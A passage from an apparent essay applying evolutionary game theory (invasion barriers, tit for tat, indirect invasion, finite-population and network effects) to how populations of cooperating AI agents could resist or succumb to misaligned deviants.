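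In one of Tu and Juang's examples, agents from three populations play an equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff, but a coalition of deviants can still upset it. Some members of the coalition lose by deviating, but shifts in payoffs within the coalition make up for their losses. Tu and Juang prove that an equilibrium is safe from all such coalitions if any group that departs from it lowers its own combined payoff. The honest marketplace fails this condition even with two players, because two residents earn 2 between them while Y and Z earn 20.

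### What to test

If a developer knows of ten ways its agents might go wrong and measures a barrier for each, the tests will match each kind of deviant against residents and against its own kind, but will leave out all 45 pairings of different deviants. Y and Z get their gains from such a pairing. When agents meet only in pairs, adding those 45 pairings is enough to calculate the payoffs in any mixture of the known types. When they meet in threes, there are also 120 combinations of three different deviants to test.

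Testing each kind of deviant separately can also make a population look more fragile than it is. Suppose that two kinds of colluding agent use incompatible secret codes. Each earns 4 against its own kind and 0 against everyone else, while residents always earn 1. The barrier against either kind alone is 25%. If both are equally common, neither outearns the residents until it makes up 25% of the population, by which point half of all agents are deviants. A measured barrier may therefore be too high or too low, but it is riskier for a developer to assume that deviants won't cooperate than to assume that they will, because if they do, the population may tolerate fewer of them than the measurement suggests.

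### Residents that differ without consequence

Residents may also come in several kinds. Suppose some stag hunters wear red hats and others wear blue ones, and hats don't affect anyone's payoff. Each kind then ties with the other in both of Maynard Smith and Price's comparisons, so neither is an ESS. Taken literally, the theory gives neither kind a barrier against all deviants, although it would still take more than 25% hare hunters to break up the hunt.

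Evolutionarily stable sets solve this problem by treating such strategies as a single unit. Every strategy in the set must be a best reply to itself. If another strategy Y does as well against a member X as X does against itself, then X must do at least as well against Y as Y does against itself, and strictly better if Y is outside the set. Narang and Shaiju, in *Robustness Against Indirect Invasions in Asymmetric Games*, extend this definition to games whose players have different roles.

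*On the Interpretation of Evolutionary Stable Sets* (Balkenborg and Schlag, 1996) explains that when a population plays a strategy in such a set, stability means no deviant spreads after a small enough invasion, and deviants from outside the set disappear. The same threshold for "small enough" applies to every resident strategy in the set and every deviant. With the hats, that threshold is again 25%, and we apply it by counting all the stag hunters together.

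This works only if the difference doesn't matter to deviants either. If thieves could spot red hats from a distance, hunters in red would earn less than hunters in blue whenever thieves were around, and a population that had drifted towards red would be easier to rob. Similarly, agents that always cooperate and agents that stop cooperating with anyone who cheats them all earn the same among themselves, but a cheat does much better against the first kind.

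## Does cooperation that rests on reciprocity have a barrier?

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation has no invasion barrier. But agents often deal with the same partner many times, and a cooperator can then stop helping a partner that doesn't help back. This reciprocity gives cooperation a barrier against defectors, often a high one. It doesn't protect against agents that cooperate with everybody, which can become common without anyone noticing and make it possible for defectors to invade.

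### Tit for tat against defectors

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent either cooperates, which gives its partner a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself, or defects, which changes neither payoff. (This *b* and *c* are unrelated to those in the general payoff table.) After each round, the pair plays another with probability δ, so an encounter lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. In an example with *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the average is ten rounds.

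Tit for tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It became famous by getting the highest average score in a computer tournament for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs. It did so without winning a single pairwise encounter, according to Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*.

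Suppose the residents play tit for tat and the deviants always defect. Over a whole encounter, the expected payoffs are

- (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) for each of two residents, who cooperate throughout,
- *b* for a defector who meets a resident, since it gets help only once,
- −*c* for that resident, which pays once and gets nothing back,
- 0 for each of two defectors.

A defector therefore earns (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) − *b* less than a resident when each meets a resident, and *c* more when each meets a defector. Dividing the first gap by the sum of the two and simplifying gives

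barrier = (δ*b* − *c*) / (δ(*b* − *c*))

In the example, the gaps are 8 and 1, so the barrier is 8/9, or about 89%. A barrier exists only if δ*b* is greater than *c*, which here means δ must be above one half. At δ = 0.6 the barrier is 33%, and at δ = 0.99 it is 99%.

On this measure, reciprocity makes cooperation much safer than it is in the stag hunt, where the barrier is 25%. A population of tit-for-tat players could apparently recover even if seven-eighths of its members became defectors.

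### How harmless agents let defectors in

Now add some unconditional cooperators, which cooperate whatever their partner does. The expected payoffs per encounter are:

| | against tit for tat | against an unconditional cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **tit for tat earns** | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| **an unconditional cooperator earns** | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| **a defector earns** | 2 | 20 | 0 |

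As long as nobody defects, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation lead to the same moves and payoffs. Tit for tat is therefore only neutrally stable, and the number of unconditional cooperators can rise or fall by chance. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) point out in *Repeated games with partner choice* that a single unconditional cooperator in a population of *N* agents has a 1/*N* chance of eventually replacing everyone else.

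Defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators. If unconditional cooperators make up a share *u* of the population and the rest play tit for tat, a lone defector earns 2 + 18*u* while everyone else earns 10. The defector earns more than the others once *u* is above 44%. Biologists and economists call this an indirect invasion, because a harmless deviant first spreads by chance, which allows a harmful one to invade that could not have done so by itself.

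The defectors' first success may not last, because they mostly live off unconditional cooperators and drive them out. Working through the replicator dynamics for these three strategies gives a simple rule for the share *x* that plays tit for tat:

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (share of defectors) × (9*x* − 1)

If there are any defectors, tit for tat's share of the population grows when it is above one ninth and shrinks when it is below, however the remaining agents divide into defectors and unconditional cooperators. So the 89% barrier still exists, but it applies to all agents that don't retaliate, including unconditional cooperators.

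Suppose 80% of agents cooperate unconditionally, 20% play tit for tat, and a handful of defectors arrive. The defectors grow to about 65% of the population before they run out of agents to exploit. Tit for tat then spreads to more than 99%. If chance had first raised the share of unconditional cooperators to 90%, the same handful of defectors would have taken over permanently.

Monitoring for defectors or changes in earnings would give no warning, because beforehand neither population contains defectors and every agent earns 10. The populations differ only in how their agents respond to being cheated, which never happens while everyone cooperates. For AI agents, the harmless deviants might come from an update that makes an assistant more accommodating, or from a developer who deletes a retaliation rule because nothing ever triggers it.

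### Is tit for tat stable?

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued in 1981 that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if partners are likely enough to meet again. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein objected in 1984 that other strategies can tie with it. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in *Nature* that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in this game.

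Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "stable". Kuhn (2025), in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, compares four tests, including a weaker one from the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak. In all four, a strategy fails if some deviant earns more against residents than residents earn against each other. The tests differ only in what they require when a deviant earns exactly as much:

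| Test | Requirement when a deviant ties against residents | Can a strategy pass in the repeated game? |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | none | yes |
| Maynard Smith | residents do better against the deviant than it does against itself | no |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | residents do at least as well as the deviant against every other strategy | no |
| Bendor and Swistak | residents do at least as well against the deviant as it does against itself | yes |

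Tit for tat passes Axelrod's test in the example, but fails Maynard Smith's because of unconditional cooperators. It also fails Boyd and Lorberbaum's requirement, which is close to the one that Ghatak and colleagues later used for several deviants at once. Two deviants, tit for two tats and suspicious tit for tat, show why. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Tit for tat and the suspicious version take turns defecting, and tit for tat earns 4.2. Tit for two tats doesn't retaliate against the suspicious version's first defection, so the two cooperate from then on and it earns 8. Tit for two tats ties with tit for tat in every other encounter among the three, so it does better than tit for tat whenever any suspicious agents are present.

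Tit for tat passes the fourth test, which is the definition of neutral stability, but so do many other strategies. Kuhn notes that the strategies that pass cover every level of cooperation from 0% to 100%, so the test can't explain why a population would be cooperative.

*The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1997) compares strategies by their minimal stabilising frequency, the smallest share of the population at which a strategy can resist any invasion. The invasion barrier is one minus this share. Bendor and Swistak proved that strategies which cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share. Less efficient strategies need a larger share, and pure defection needs the largest. They concluded that Axelrod was partly wrong, but right that retaliatory cooperation has an advantage.

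In the running example, tit for tat needs only 11% of the population to hold off plain defectors, but another deviant can do better by using its first move to recognize its own kind. It defects in the first round, then cooperates with any partner that also defected in that round and defects against all others. It earns 2 against tit for tat and 9 against its own kind, while tit for tat earns −1 against it. The barrier is 8/18, or 44%, exactly half the barrier against plain defectors. No other deterministic deviant that earns less against tit for tat than tit for tat earns against itself lowers the barrier further, so tit for tat needs 56% of the population to be safe from every such deviant. Pure defection needs 89%, because tit for tat can invade it from a share of just over 11%.

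These figures measure how well a strategy withstands a sudden change in the population, not slow drift towards agents that earn the same as the residents. Bendor and Swistak's result can therefore be correct even though a population of tit-for-tat players gradually loses its ability to retaliate.

### When complexity has a cost

The analysis so far has assumed that being able to retaliate doesn't lower an agent's payoff. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) adds a small penalty for complexity. It treats each strategy as a machine with internal states. Each state determines the machine's next move and which state it enters after seeing its partner's move. A machine that always defects needs one state, and tit for tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each state lowers the agent's average payoff per round by *k*. For an AI agent, this penalty might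 correspond to the computing needed to keep and consult records of its partners.

Even a tiny deduction per state breaks the tie in favor of unconditional cooperation. If the deduction *k* is 0.01 in the example, tit-for-tat players average 0.98 per round among themselves, while an unconditional cooperator, which needs only one state, averages 0.99, so tit for tat has no barrier against it.

Any machine with a state that it never uses against its own kind has the same problem, because a deviant can drop that state and avoid the charge for it. A cooperative strategy can prevent this by using its defecting states at the start of every encounter. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1, δ = 0.9 and a small enough *k*, one strategy that works defects for two rounds, then cooperates, and starts over if the partner defects after those two rounds. Before the charge is subtracted, two agents using this strategy get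 81% of the payoff from full cooperation. Defecting for only one round would not deter defectors.

This strategy is neutrally stable, but it too is open to indirect invasion. A deviant can have the same three states but not go back to the beginning after a defection. It has the same complexity penalty and earns the same payoff, so it can spread by chance, and defectors can then exploit it. Van Veelen and García show that every strategy with some cooperation has a weakness of this kind when complexity is penalized. Pure defection is then the only ESS, and it also has a uniform invasion barrier.

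To find that barrier, consider a deviant with *N* states that first cooperates with a defector in round *n*. When payoffs are averages per round, round *n* has a weight of (1 − δ)δⁿ⁻¹, and that round and all later ones together have a weight of δⁿ⁻¹. The average payoffs are then

- −*k* for a defector against a defector,
- at most −(1 − δ)δⁿ⁻¹*c* − *Nk* for the deviant against a defector, because it pays for helping at least once,
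- at least (1 − δ)δⁿ⁻¹*b* − *k* for a defector against the deviant, because it gets help at least once,
- at most δⁿ⁻¹(*b* − *c*) − *Nk* for the deviant against its own kind, because they can't start cooperating before round *n*.

Against defectors, the deviant does worse than a defector by at least (1 − δ)δⁿ⁻¹*c* + (*N* − 1)*k*. Against its own kind, it does better than a defector by at most δⁿ⁻¹(*b* − *c*) − (1 − δ)δⁿ⁻¹*b* − (*N* − 1)*k*. When we add the two gaps, the complexity charges cancel and the total is δⁿ(*b* − *c*). Dividing the first gap by this total gives

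barrier ≥ ((1/δ − 1)*c* + (*N* − 1)*k*/δⁿ) / (*b* − *c*)

One line of the proof in the 2012 working paper has a minus sign before (*N* − 1)*k* where there should be a plus, but the final formula is correct. If the second gap isn't positive, defectors do better at every share and the barrier is 100%. It is also 100% against any more complex machine that always defects against its own kind, since that machine incurs a larger complexity penalty for the same behaviour.

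The most dangerous deviant is tit for tat, which has two states and cooperates in the first round. In the example, the barrier against it is 12.2% when *k* is 0.01 and falls towards 11.1% as *k* goes to zero. So the only strategy with a barrier against every deviant is an undesirable one, and its barrier isn't high.

### A barrier that simulated populations get around

Van Veelen and García's simulations show that a population of defectors can leave pure defection without more than 11% of its members changing at once. Populations regularly do so when complex strategies carry only a small payoff penalty, and the smaller the penalty, the more they cooperate on average.

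Populations of defectors can leave defection through suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner's last move. Among defectors it always defects, like them, but it is charged for one extra state. It therefore earns less than they do at every population share, and the barrier against it is 100%. But when *k* is 0.001, its disadvantage is only a thousandth of the difference between the benefit and the cost of cooperating, so chance can easily outweigh it. Once suspicious agents are common, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds can invade, because suspicious agents respond to its first move by cooperating. In the example, this strategy earns 8 per encounter with suspicious agents before the charge for states, while suspicious agents earn nothing among themselves.

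When *k* is small, the barrier therefore does not reflect how the simulated populations behave. For any *k* above zero, however small, the formula gives pure defection a barrier of at least 11%. At *k* = 0, suspicious agents tie with defectors and there is no uniform barrier. The simulated populations show no such jump, and their average cooperation rises gradually as *k* falls, towards the level it has when complexity is free. The later version, *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019), finds that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and that level, depending on how small the cost is and how large the population is.

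García and van Veelen (2016) prove in *In and out of equilibrium I* that, without a complexity cost, no strategy resists indirect invasion if δ is high enough. A cooperative equilibrium depends on the threat of punishing defection, but nobody has to punish while everyone cooperates. A mutant that has lost the ability to punish therefore earns the same as the residents and can spread by chance. Defectors can then invade. An equilibrium of defectors can also be invaded indirectly, because agents that would reciprocate cooperation can spread by chance while nobody offers it.

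The same is true of more sophisticated strategies. The proof covers every deterministic rule for choosing the next move from the history of play, including rules that no computer could run. It also covers mixtures of finitely many strategies.

In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) tested the theory in simulations. The agents are machines like those in the complexity model, but with no penalty for having more states and no limit on their number. In each generation, agents are paired at random, each pair plays a repeated game, and agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Occasionally a mutation adds or deletes a state, changes a state's move, or changes a transition between states, so enough mutations can turn any machine into any other.

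To work out how each population had left its equilibrium, García and van Veelen looked only at the most common strategies that together made up at least 90% of the population. They checked whether each newcomer had earned more than, less than or the same as the strategy it displaced. If an equilibrium gave way to one or more equally successful strategies and then to a more successful one, they counted a single indirect invasion. With more than 500 agents, over 80% of the departures from equilibrium were indirect invasions, and with 1,000 agents all of them were.

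The sample runs that García and van Veelen plot swing back and forth between cooperation and defection. Their payoffs correspond to *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, with δ = 0.75, so tit for tat has a barrier of 83% against defectors. Even a barrier this high evidently doesn't keep a population cooperative for long when agents that don't resist defectors can replace those that do.

### Would mistakes help?

Selection doesn't remove unconditional cooperators because retaliation never happens. If agents sometimes defect by mistake, retaliation does happen, and strategies that differ only in how they respond to defection earn different payoffs. Boyd showed in 1989 that some strategies can then be evolutionarily stable.

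When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. If every move in the example has a 1% chance of going wrong, a tit-for-tat player earns about 9.2 per encounter with another tit-for-tat player, while an unconditional cooperator earns about 9.7. Mistakes therefore break the tie in favour of unconditional cooperators, which defectors can exploit.

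Win-stay, lose-shift handles mistakes better. It starts by cooperating, repeats its last move if that earned at least as much as mutual cooperation, and switches otherwise. If one of two such agents defects by mistake, it earns more than it would from mutual cooperation and defects again, while its partner earns less and switches to defection. Both then earn too little, so both switch back to cooperation. But if the partner always cooperates, the agent continues to earn more and keeps defecting. Mistakes therefore put unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage, so they can't spread by neutral drift.

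Dal Bó and Pujals (2012) prove in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* that, if players are patient enough and mistakes rare enough, this strategy withstands invasions up to some fixed size by any combination of other strategies, however many there are. Pure defection has no such guarantee. Neither does grim, which cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects forever, because agents that never forgive lose too much after a mistake. They also show that comparing the strategy with each rival separately would not establish the guarantee, because two rivals that each fail alone can succeed together, as in the honest marketplace, even when both groups are small.

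Win-stay, lose-shift can have a lower barrier against defectors than tit for tat, though, because it cooperates with a defector every second round and is exploited each time. Without mistakes, a defector in the running example earns 10.5 against it, more than the 10 that each of two cooperators earns, so there is no barrier. If the benefit is 3 instead of 2, the barrier is 44%, compared with 94% for tit for tat. Human players also seem to use the strategy rarely. Dal Bó and Pujals note that it has received little support in experiments, but they hope someone will test it in populations where it is already common.

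How often mistakes happen also matters. If they are extremely rare, an unconditional cooperator loses almost nothing by being unable to retaliate, and it can still become common by chance. Graser and colleagues cite a result that vanishingly small error rates have a vanishingly small effect on which strategies evolve. This is consistent with Dal Bó and Pujals's proof that payoffs will push back a small enough invasion, because when mistakes are very rare, the push may be too weak to prevent drift, just as it was with very small complexity costs. The operator of an AI marketplace could perhaps strengthen the push by staging occasional defections and rewarding the agents that respond properly.

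### Restricting the strategies

The proof that a population can leave every equilibrium also depends on the necessary deviants eventually appearing. If agents could choose only between tit for tat and constant defection, the 89% barrier would hold, because no agent could become an unconditional cooperator. Many simulations have used restricted sets of strategies like this one, partly because the full set is large.

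Which strategy does well depends on the set of strategies agents can use. Hilbe and colleagues report that when agents can respond only to their partner's last move, evolution often leads from defection through tit for tat to a more generous version, which sometimes forgives a defection. When agents can also respond to their own last move, evolution often leads to win-stay, lose-shift. The strategies they call "partners" cooperate with each other but punish anyone who exploits them. In the limit of very large populations and endless encounters, all partners are evolutionarily robust, meaning that no deviant is more likely to take over than it would be if it did exactly as well as the partners. Harmless deviants can still take over by chance.

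Adding one strategy to a restricted set can undo the benefit of the restriction. When tit for tat, unconditional cooperation and constant defection are all available, van Veelen and García find that the population cycles from defection to tit for tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. By changing the population size and the penalty for complexity, they can make the population spend nearly all its time cooperating or nearly all its time defecting.

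The set of strategies AI agents can adopt depends on who can change the agents and how. A company running all the agents on its platform could require each one to pass a retaliation test before every update. On an open marketplace, where users write their own instructions, overly accommodating agents would be hard to keep out, especially since they look like ideal customers. García and van Veelen conclude that the way agents explore new strategies matters more for cooperation than how clever the strategies are.

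Agents that can inspect each other's rules can also refuse to cooperate with unconditional cooperators. Among Chassang's strict farmers, one that shared its beer but traded with everybody would immediately lose its partners, so it would earn less than the others. Tit for tat can't make this distinction because it responds only to what its partner did, and an unconditional cooperator always cooperates.

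### How long cooperation lasts

A population may cooperate for a long time even if it will eventually stop. Hilbe and colleagues describe cooperation as coming and going in cycles, and the relative length of the cooperative and uncooperative periods determines the overall level of cooperation. *In and Out of Equilibrium* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2010) reports early simulations in which populations were reasonably cooperative on average, even though they kept leaving every equilibrium they reached.

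Whether that is good enough depends on how long the cooperative periods last compared with the life of the system. If a cooperative period typically lasts thousands of rounds of copying and the developers replace the agents after a hundred, indirect invasion may hardly matter. A system meant to run unattended for years would be more exposed. The barrier doesn't measure how long drift takes, so it can't help developers work out which case they are in.

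Graser and colleagues studied agents that can also leave a partner and find a new one who knows nothing about their past. This option removes tit for tat's barrier. A deviant can defect in the first round, leave, and do the same to the next partner. In a population of tit-for-tat players, it would earn 2 in every round of the running example, while the residents earn 1. No strategy that cooperates from the first round is an equilibrium under these conditions, so cooperative agents have to begin each new partnership by defecting at least once.

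Yet the option to leave raised average cooperation in their simulations by 42% across a wide range of benefits and continuation probabilities. Populations escaped from pure defection sooner, and some of the new cooperative equilibria lasted longer, partly because cooperators stayed together and defectors mostly met one another. Even so, average cooperation never exceeded 78.5% for any combination of benefit and continuation probability, and every equilibrium remained open to indirect invasion.

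## How do population size, chance and matching change the tolerance?

The 25% barrier in the stag hunt depends on the population being so large that chance effects average out. In a group of ten or a hundred agents, chance can push the share of misaligned agents over the barrier from well below it, or bring it back down from above. In a finite population, the barrier therefore affects how likely a takeover is, but doesn't determine whether one happens.

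The usual model is the Moran process. At each step, chance selects one agent for copying, favouring agents with high payoffs, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. If no new deviants arrive, one type eventually takes over the whole population, as *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) explains. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, give a formula for the chance that a type takes over from any starting number. If an agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its payoff, the formula gives these chances of takeover by hare hunters:

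| Deviants at the start | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 16% | 5% | less than 1 in 10 million |
| **20%** | 36% | 30% | 4% |
| **30%** | 56% | 74% | 97% |

With 1,000 agents, the risk rises almost vertically at the barrier, but with ten, each additional deviant raises it by about 20 percentage points, so the barrier is hard to locate.

### Stability in a finite population

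A neutral type, which earns the same as everyone else, has a 1/*N* chance of taking over a population of *N* agents from a single copy. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, use this as their yardstick. They call a resident strategy stable in a population of size *N* if

- a single deviant earns less than the residents, and
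- the deviant's type has less than a 1/*N* chance of taking over.

In the stag hunt, cooperation meets the payoff condition only if there are at least six agents. In a team of four, a lone hare hunter earns 3, while each cooperator averages 2.67 because one of its three partners is the hare hunter. The hare hunter has an advantage because it is never paired with itself. With five agents, the hare hunter and the cooperators earn the same average payoff.

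Cooperation fails the takeover condition at every population size if selection is weak, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on which agents get copied. In the letters of the original payoff table, Nowak and colleagues' result is that weak selection favours the deviant's type replacing the residents if

*d*(*N* − 2) + *c*(2*N* − 1) > *b*(*N* + 1) + *a*(2*N* − 4)

For the stag hunt this becomes 9*N* − 9 > 8*N* − 16, which is always true. Hare hunting is stable against cooperators at every population size. In the running example of the repeated game, tit for tat is also stable against defectors if there are at least three agents.

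### The one-third law

When *N* is large, the inequality means that weak selection favours a deviant's type replacing the residents if the barrier against it is below one third. The stag hunt's barrier is 25%, so cooperation fails this test. With a hare worth 3, a stag would have to be worth more than 4.5 to each hunter for cooperation to pass.

The third comes from giving more weight to payoffs when deviants are few. A takeover starts with one deviant and succeeds if the number reaches *N*, but most attempts end early. When selection is weak, the payoff difference with *i* deviants has a weight proportional to *N* − *i*, and the average share of deviants under these weights is one third. Since the residents' lead changes linearly with the deviants' share, it is enough to compare payoffs at that average. With one third hare hunters, a cooperator earns 2.67 and a hare hunter 3. *Finite populations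 with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) gives an equivalent explanation, that an agent on average meets residents twice as often as deviants.

"Favours" here means only that a type is more likely to take over than a neutral type, and the difference can be small. Suppose that in a team of ten, each agent's chance of being copied depends 1% on its payoff and 99% on a constant. A lone hare hunter's type then takes over with a probability of about 10.3%, compared with 10% for a neutral type. In a large population, the probability is never more than about a fifth higher than for a neutral type. With 1,000 agents, it is at most 0.12%, compared with 0.1% for a neutral type, so nearly all lone deviants still disappear.

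The weak-selection approximation also requires weaker selection in larger populations. The weight of payoffs in an agent's chance of being copied is *w*, which was 0.01 in the team of ten. The expansion in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* requires *w* times the population size *N* to approach zero. In a large stag hunt, the hare hunter's advantage over a neutral type disappears once *wN* exceeds about 6.5. For that advantage to persist in a market of a million agents, payoffs would have to contribute less than about 0.00065% to what gets copied, which seems unlikely if users choose agents for their earnings.

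*The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory* (Sample and Allen, 2016) shows that the order in which selection becomes weak and the population grows matters. The one-third law holds if selection becomes weak first. If the population grows first, a strategy is protected whenever it does strictly better against itself than the deviant does against it, however low its barrier. The law is therefore a better guide to a small team than to a large market, even though the "one third" comes from letting the population grow.

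*Universality of weak selection* (2010) finds that the law holds for many ways of copying agents. But *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* finds that results for weak selection in finite populations don't generally carry over to stronger selection. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that a similar rule may not hold when the population's size fluctuates, as it would on a marketplace where users start and stop agents.

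### Waiting for bad luck

When payoffs fully determine the chances of being copied, hare hunting spreads from one agent to a whole team of ten about one time in six. The chance of such a takeover falls to about 1 in 780 with 100 agents and about 1 in 10¹⁸ with 1,000. Every 61 extra agents make it roughly ten times less likely. A larger population also produces more deviants, but only in proportion to its size, so the expected wait for a takeover still grows roughly exponentially with the population.

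The takeover itself can be quick. Antal and Scheuring show that in games like the stag hunt, a successful takeover takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *N* ln *N*. Since *N* steps replace each agent once on average, going from 1,000 agents to a million only doubles the average number of times each agent is replaced during the takeover. A large market that had been stable for years could therefore collapse with hardly more warning than a much smaller one.

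Economists have studied the same problem with agents that choose their own actions. In a model by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, agents usually pick the action that would earn the most against the current population, but occasionally pick another by mistake or as an experiment. The three economists compare two stable states by counting how many agents have to deviate at once to move the population from each state to the other.

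If three members of a team of ten stag hunters deviate at once, the other seven expect a payoff of only 2.67 from hunting stag, so they switch to hare. To restore cooperation, at least eight hare hunters must switch to stag at once, because seven would only recreate the mixture that collapsed. If each agent has a 1% chance of deviating in any round, three or more stag hunters deviate together about once in 8,800 rounds, while eight or more hare hunters do so about once in 230 trillion. In the long run, the team therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare, even if it starts with perfect cooperation.

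Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, turned this kind of counting into a general method. A state's radius is the smallest number of deviations that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. Its coradius is the smallest number that is enough to reach it from any other state. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the state is stochastically stable, meaning that the population spends almost all its time there when deviations are rare enough. For hare hunting in the team of ten, the radius is eight and the coradius is three. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) applies the same test to agents that take risk into account. Risk-averse agents would presumably give up on the stag sooner, since hunting hare has a certain payoff.

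In a large stag hunt, cooperation passes Ellison's test only if its barrier is above 50%, so a stag has to be worth more than 6. Sample and Allen find the same threshold in the Moran process. If the residents' barrier is below 50%, deviants replace residents more readily than residents replace deviants, regardless of which assumption is applied first.

But cooperation can last a very long time before it ends. With 100 agents and the same 1% chance of deviating, the 25 simultaneous deviations needed to end cooperation happen about once in 10²⁷ rounds. Szabó and Fáth likewise note that a stag-hunting population ends up mostly near universal hare hunting, but only after an enormous wait if the population is large or mistakes are rare. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concludes that history largely determines how agents play in large populations with uniform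 matching. A market that starts out cooperative would probably remain so for its whole life if deviations are independent, but they aren't independent when a faulty update can hit every copy of a model.

### Meeting one's own kind

So far, agents have met at random. Assortment, the tendency to meet one's own type more often than that, changes the barrier itself. Suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability *r*, and otherwise meets someone at random. If a share *s* of the population hunts hare, a cooperator now has only a (1 − *r*)*s* chance of meeting a hare hunter. It expects 4 − 4(1 − *r*)*s*, while a hare hunter still earns 3. The two are equal at

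barrier = 0.25 / (1 − *r*)

The barrier is about 28% when *r* = 0.1 and 50% when *r* = 0.5. When *r* is 0.75 or higher, cooperators do better than deviants at any share of deviants below 100%.

Assortment can even create a barrier where there was none. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays 1 to give its partner 2. When pairing is random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive this help, so cooperators do worse by the 1 they pay. With assortment, cooperators receive help more often than defectors do, and their average payoff minus that of defectors is 2*r* − 1, whatever their share of the population. Cooperation therefore has no barrier if *r* is below one half and a barrier of 100% if *r* is above it. This is a case of Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain altruism between relatives. *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*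 (Boyd and Schonmann, 2019) describes the rule's core idea as that altruism depends on assortment.

Deviants that help each other also benefit from meeting their own kind. The colluding agents, for example, earn 4 against their own type and 0 against everyone else, while residents always earn 1. Under random matching, the barrier against them is 25%. With assortment it is (0.25 − *r*)/(1 − *r*), which is about 17% at *r* = 0.1 and zero at *r* = 0.25. A marketplace that lets agents choose familiar partners might therefore protect its cooperators from hare hunters but make it easier for colluders to invade.

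Assortment works especially well together with reciprocity. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, combined the two in a model where mutations can again produce any finite machine. With reciprocity alone, defection was substantially more common than cooperation. Adding a small amount of assortment produced high levels of cooperation, through strategies that cooperate conditionally.

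The running example of the repeated game suggests why so little assortment is needed. When tit for tat is rare among defectors, it earns 10 from its own kind and −1 from defectors, or 11*r* − 1 on average, while defectors earn nothing from each other. Once *r* exceeds about 9%, defection has no barrier against tit for tat. In this example, assortment does much less to protect a cooperating population from indirect invasion. At *r* = 0.1, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up 51% of a tit-for-tat population, compared with 44% under random matching.

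Too much repetition can reduce cooperation when assortment is already high, because reciprocity can also protect defectors from invasion, according to the Max Planck Society's summary, *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012). García's suggested recipe for human cooperation is "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition".

### Networks

On a network, agents deal only with their neighbours, so a cooperator's payoff depends on the share of deviants among them. Suppose a million stag hunters form a ring, each playing with the agents on its left and right, and two adjacent agents switch to hares. The cooperators on either side of them now have one deviant neighbour each. They expect 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hares, so they switch, and their own neighbours then face the same choice. If everyone chooses the best reply to its neighbours' last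 moves, the two deviants convert the whole ring in about half a million rounds, whereas under random matching the same conversion would take a quarter of a million deviants.

On the ring, an agent at the edge of a block of deviants has deviants for half its neighbours, so a barrier below 50% doesn't stop the block from growing. If a stag is worth 12, cooperation has a barrier of 75%, and two adjacent stag hunters can convert a ring of hare hunters by the same process. Local interaction can therefore bring a population to its long-run outcome sooner. Ellison's 1993 paper finds that evolutionary forces, rather than history, may determine the outcome when agents interact with small sets of neighbours. Ellison's later paper adds that evolution is faster when it can proceed in small steps between intermediate resting points.

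The shape of the network also matters. On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, a cooperator facing a straight edge of deviants has only one deviant neighbour. If a stag is worth 4.1, the cooperator expects 3.075 from hunting stag and keeps doing so, which stops a rectangular block of deviants from growing. On the ring, deviants would spread with the same payoffs and 27% barrier.

How agents revise their behaviour matters at least as much. Suppose each agent on the original ring, with stags worth 4, copies the highest earner among itself and its two neighbours instead of choosing a best reply. A cooperator at the edge of a large block of cooperators earns 2 on average, but its cooperative neighbour further inside earns 4, so it keeps cooperating. The hare hunter next to it sees nobody earning more than 3, so it doesn't change either. If agents can see earnings up to two places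 away, the hare hunter at the edge sees the cooperator earning 4 and copies it, so cooperation spreads.

Clustering therefore protects cooperators when agents copy success and can see how well cooperative groups are doing, but it helps deviants when agents respond only to their neighbours, because a few deviants can then form a local majority. Showing agents how distant agents earn their payoffs could help a marketplace as much as raising the barrier would, although it would help deviants if they earned more than cooperators.

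### A team of ten and a market of a million

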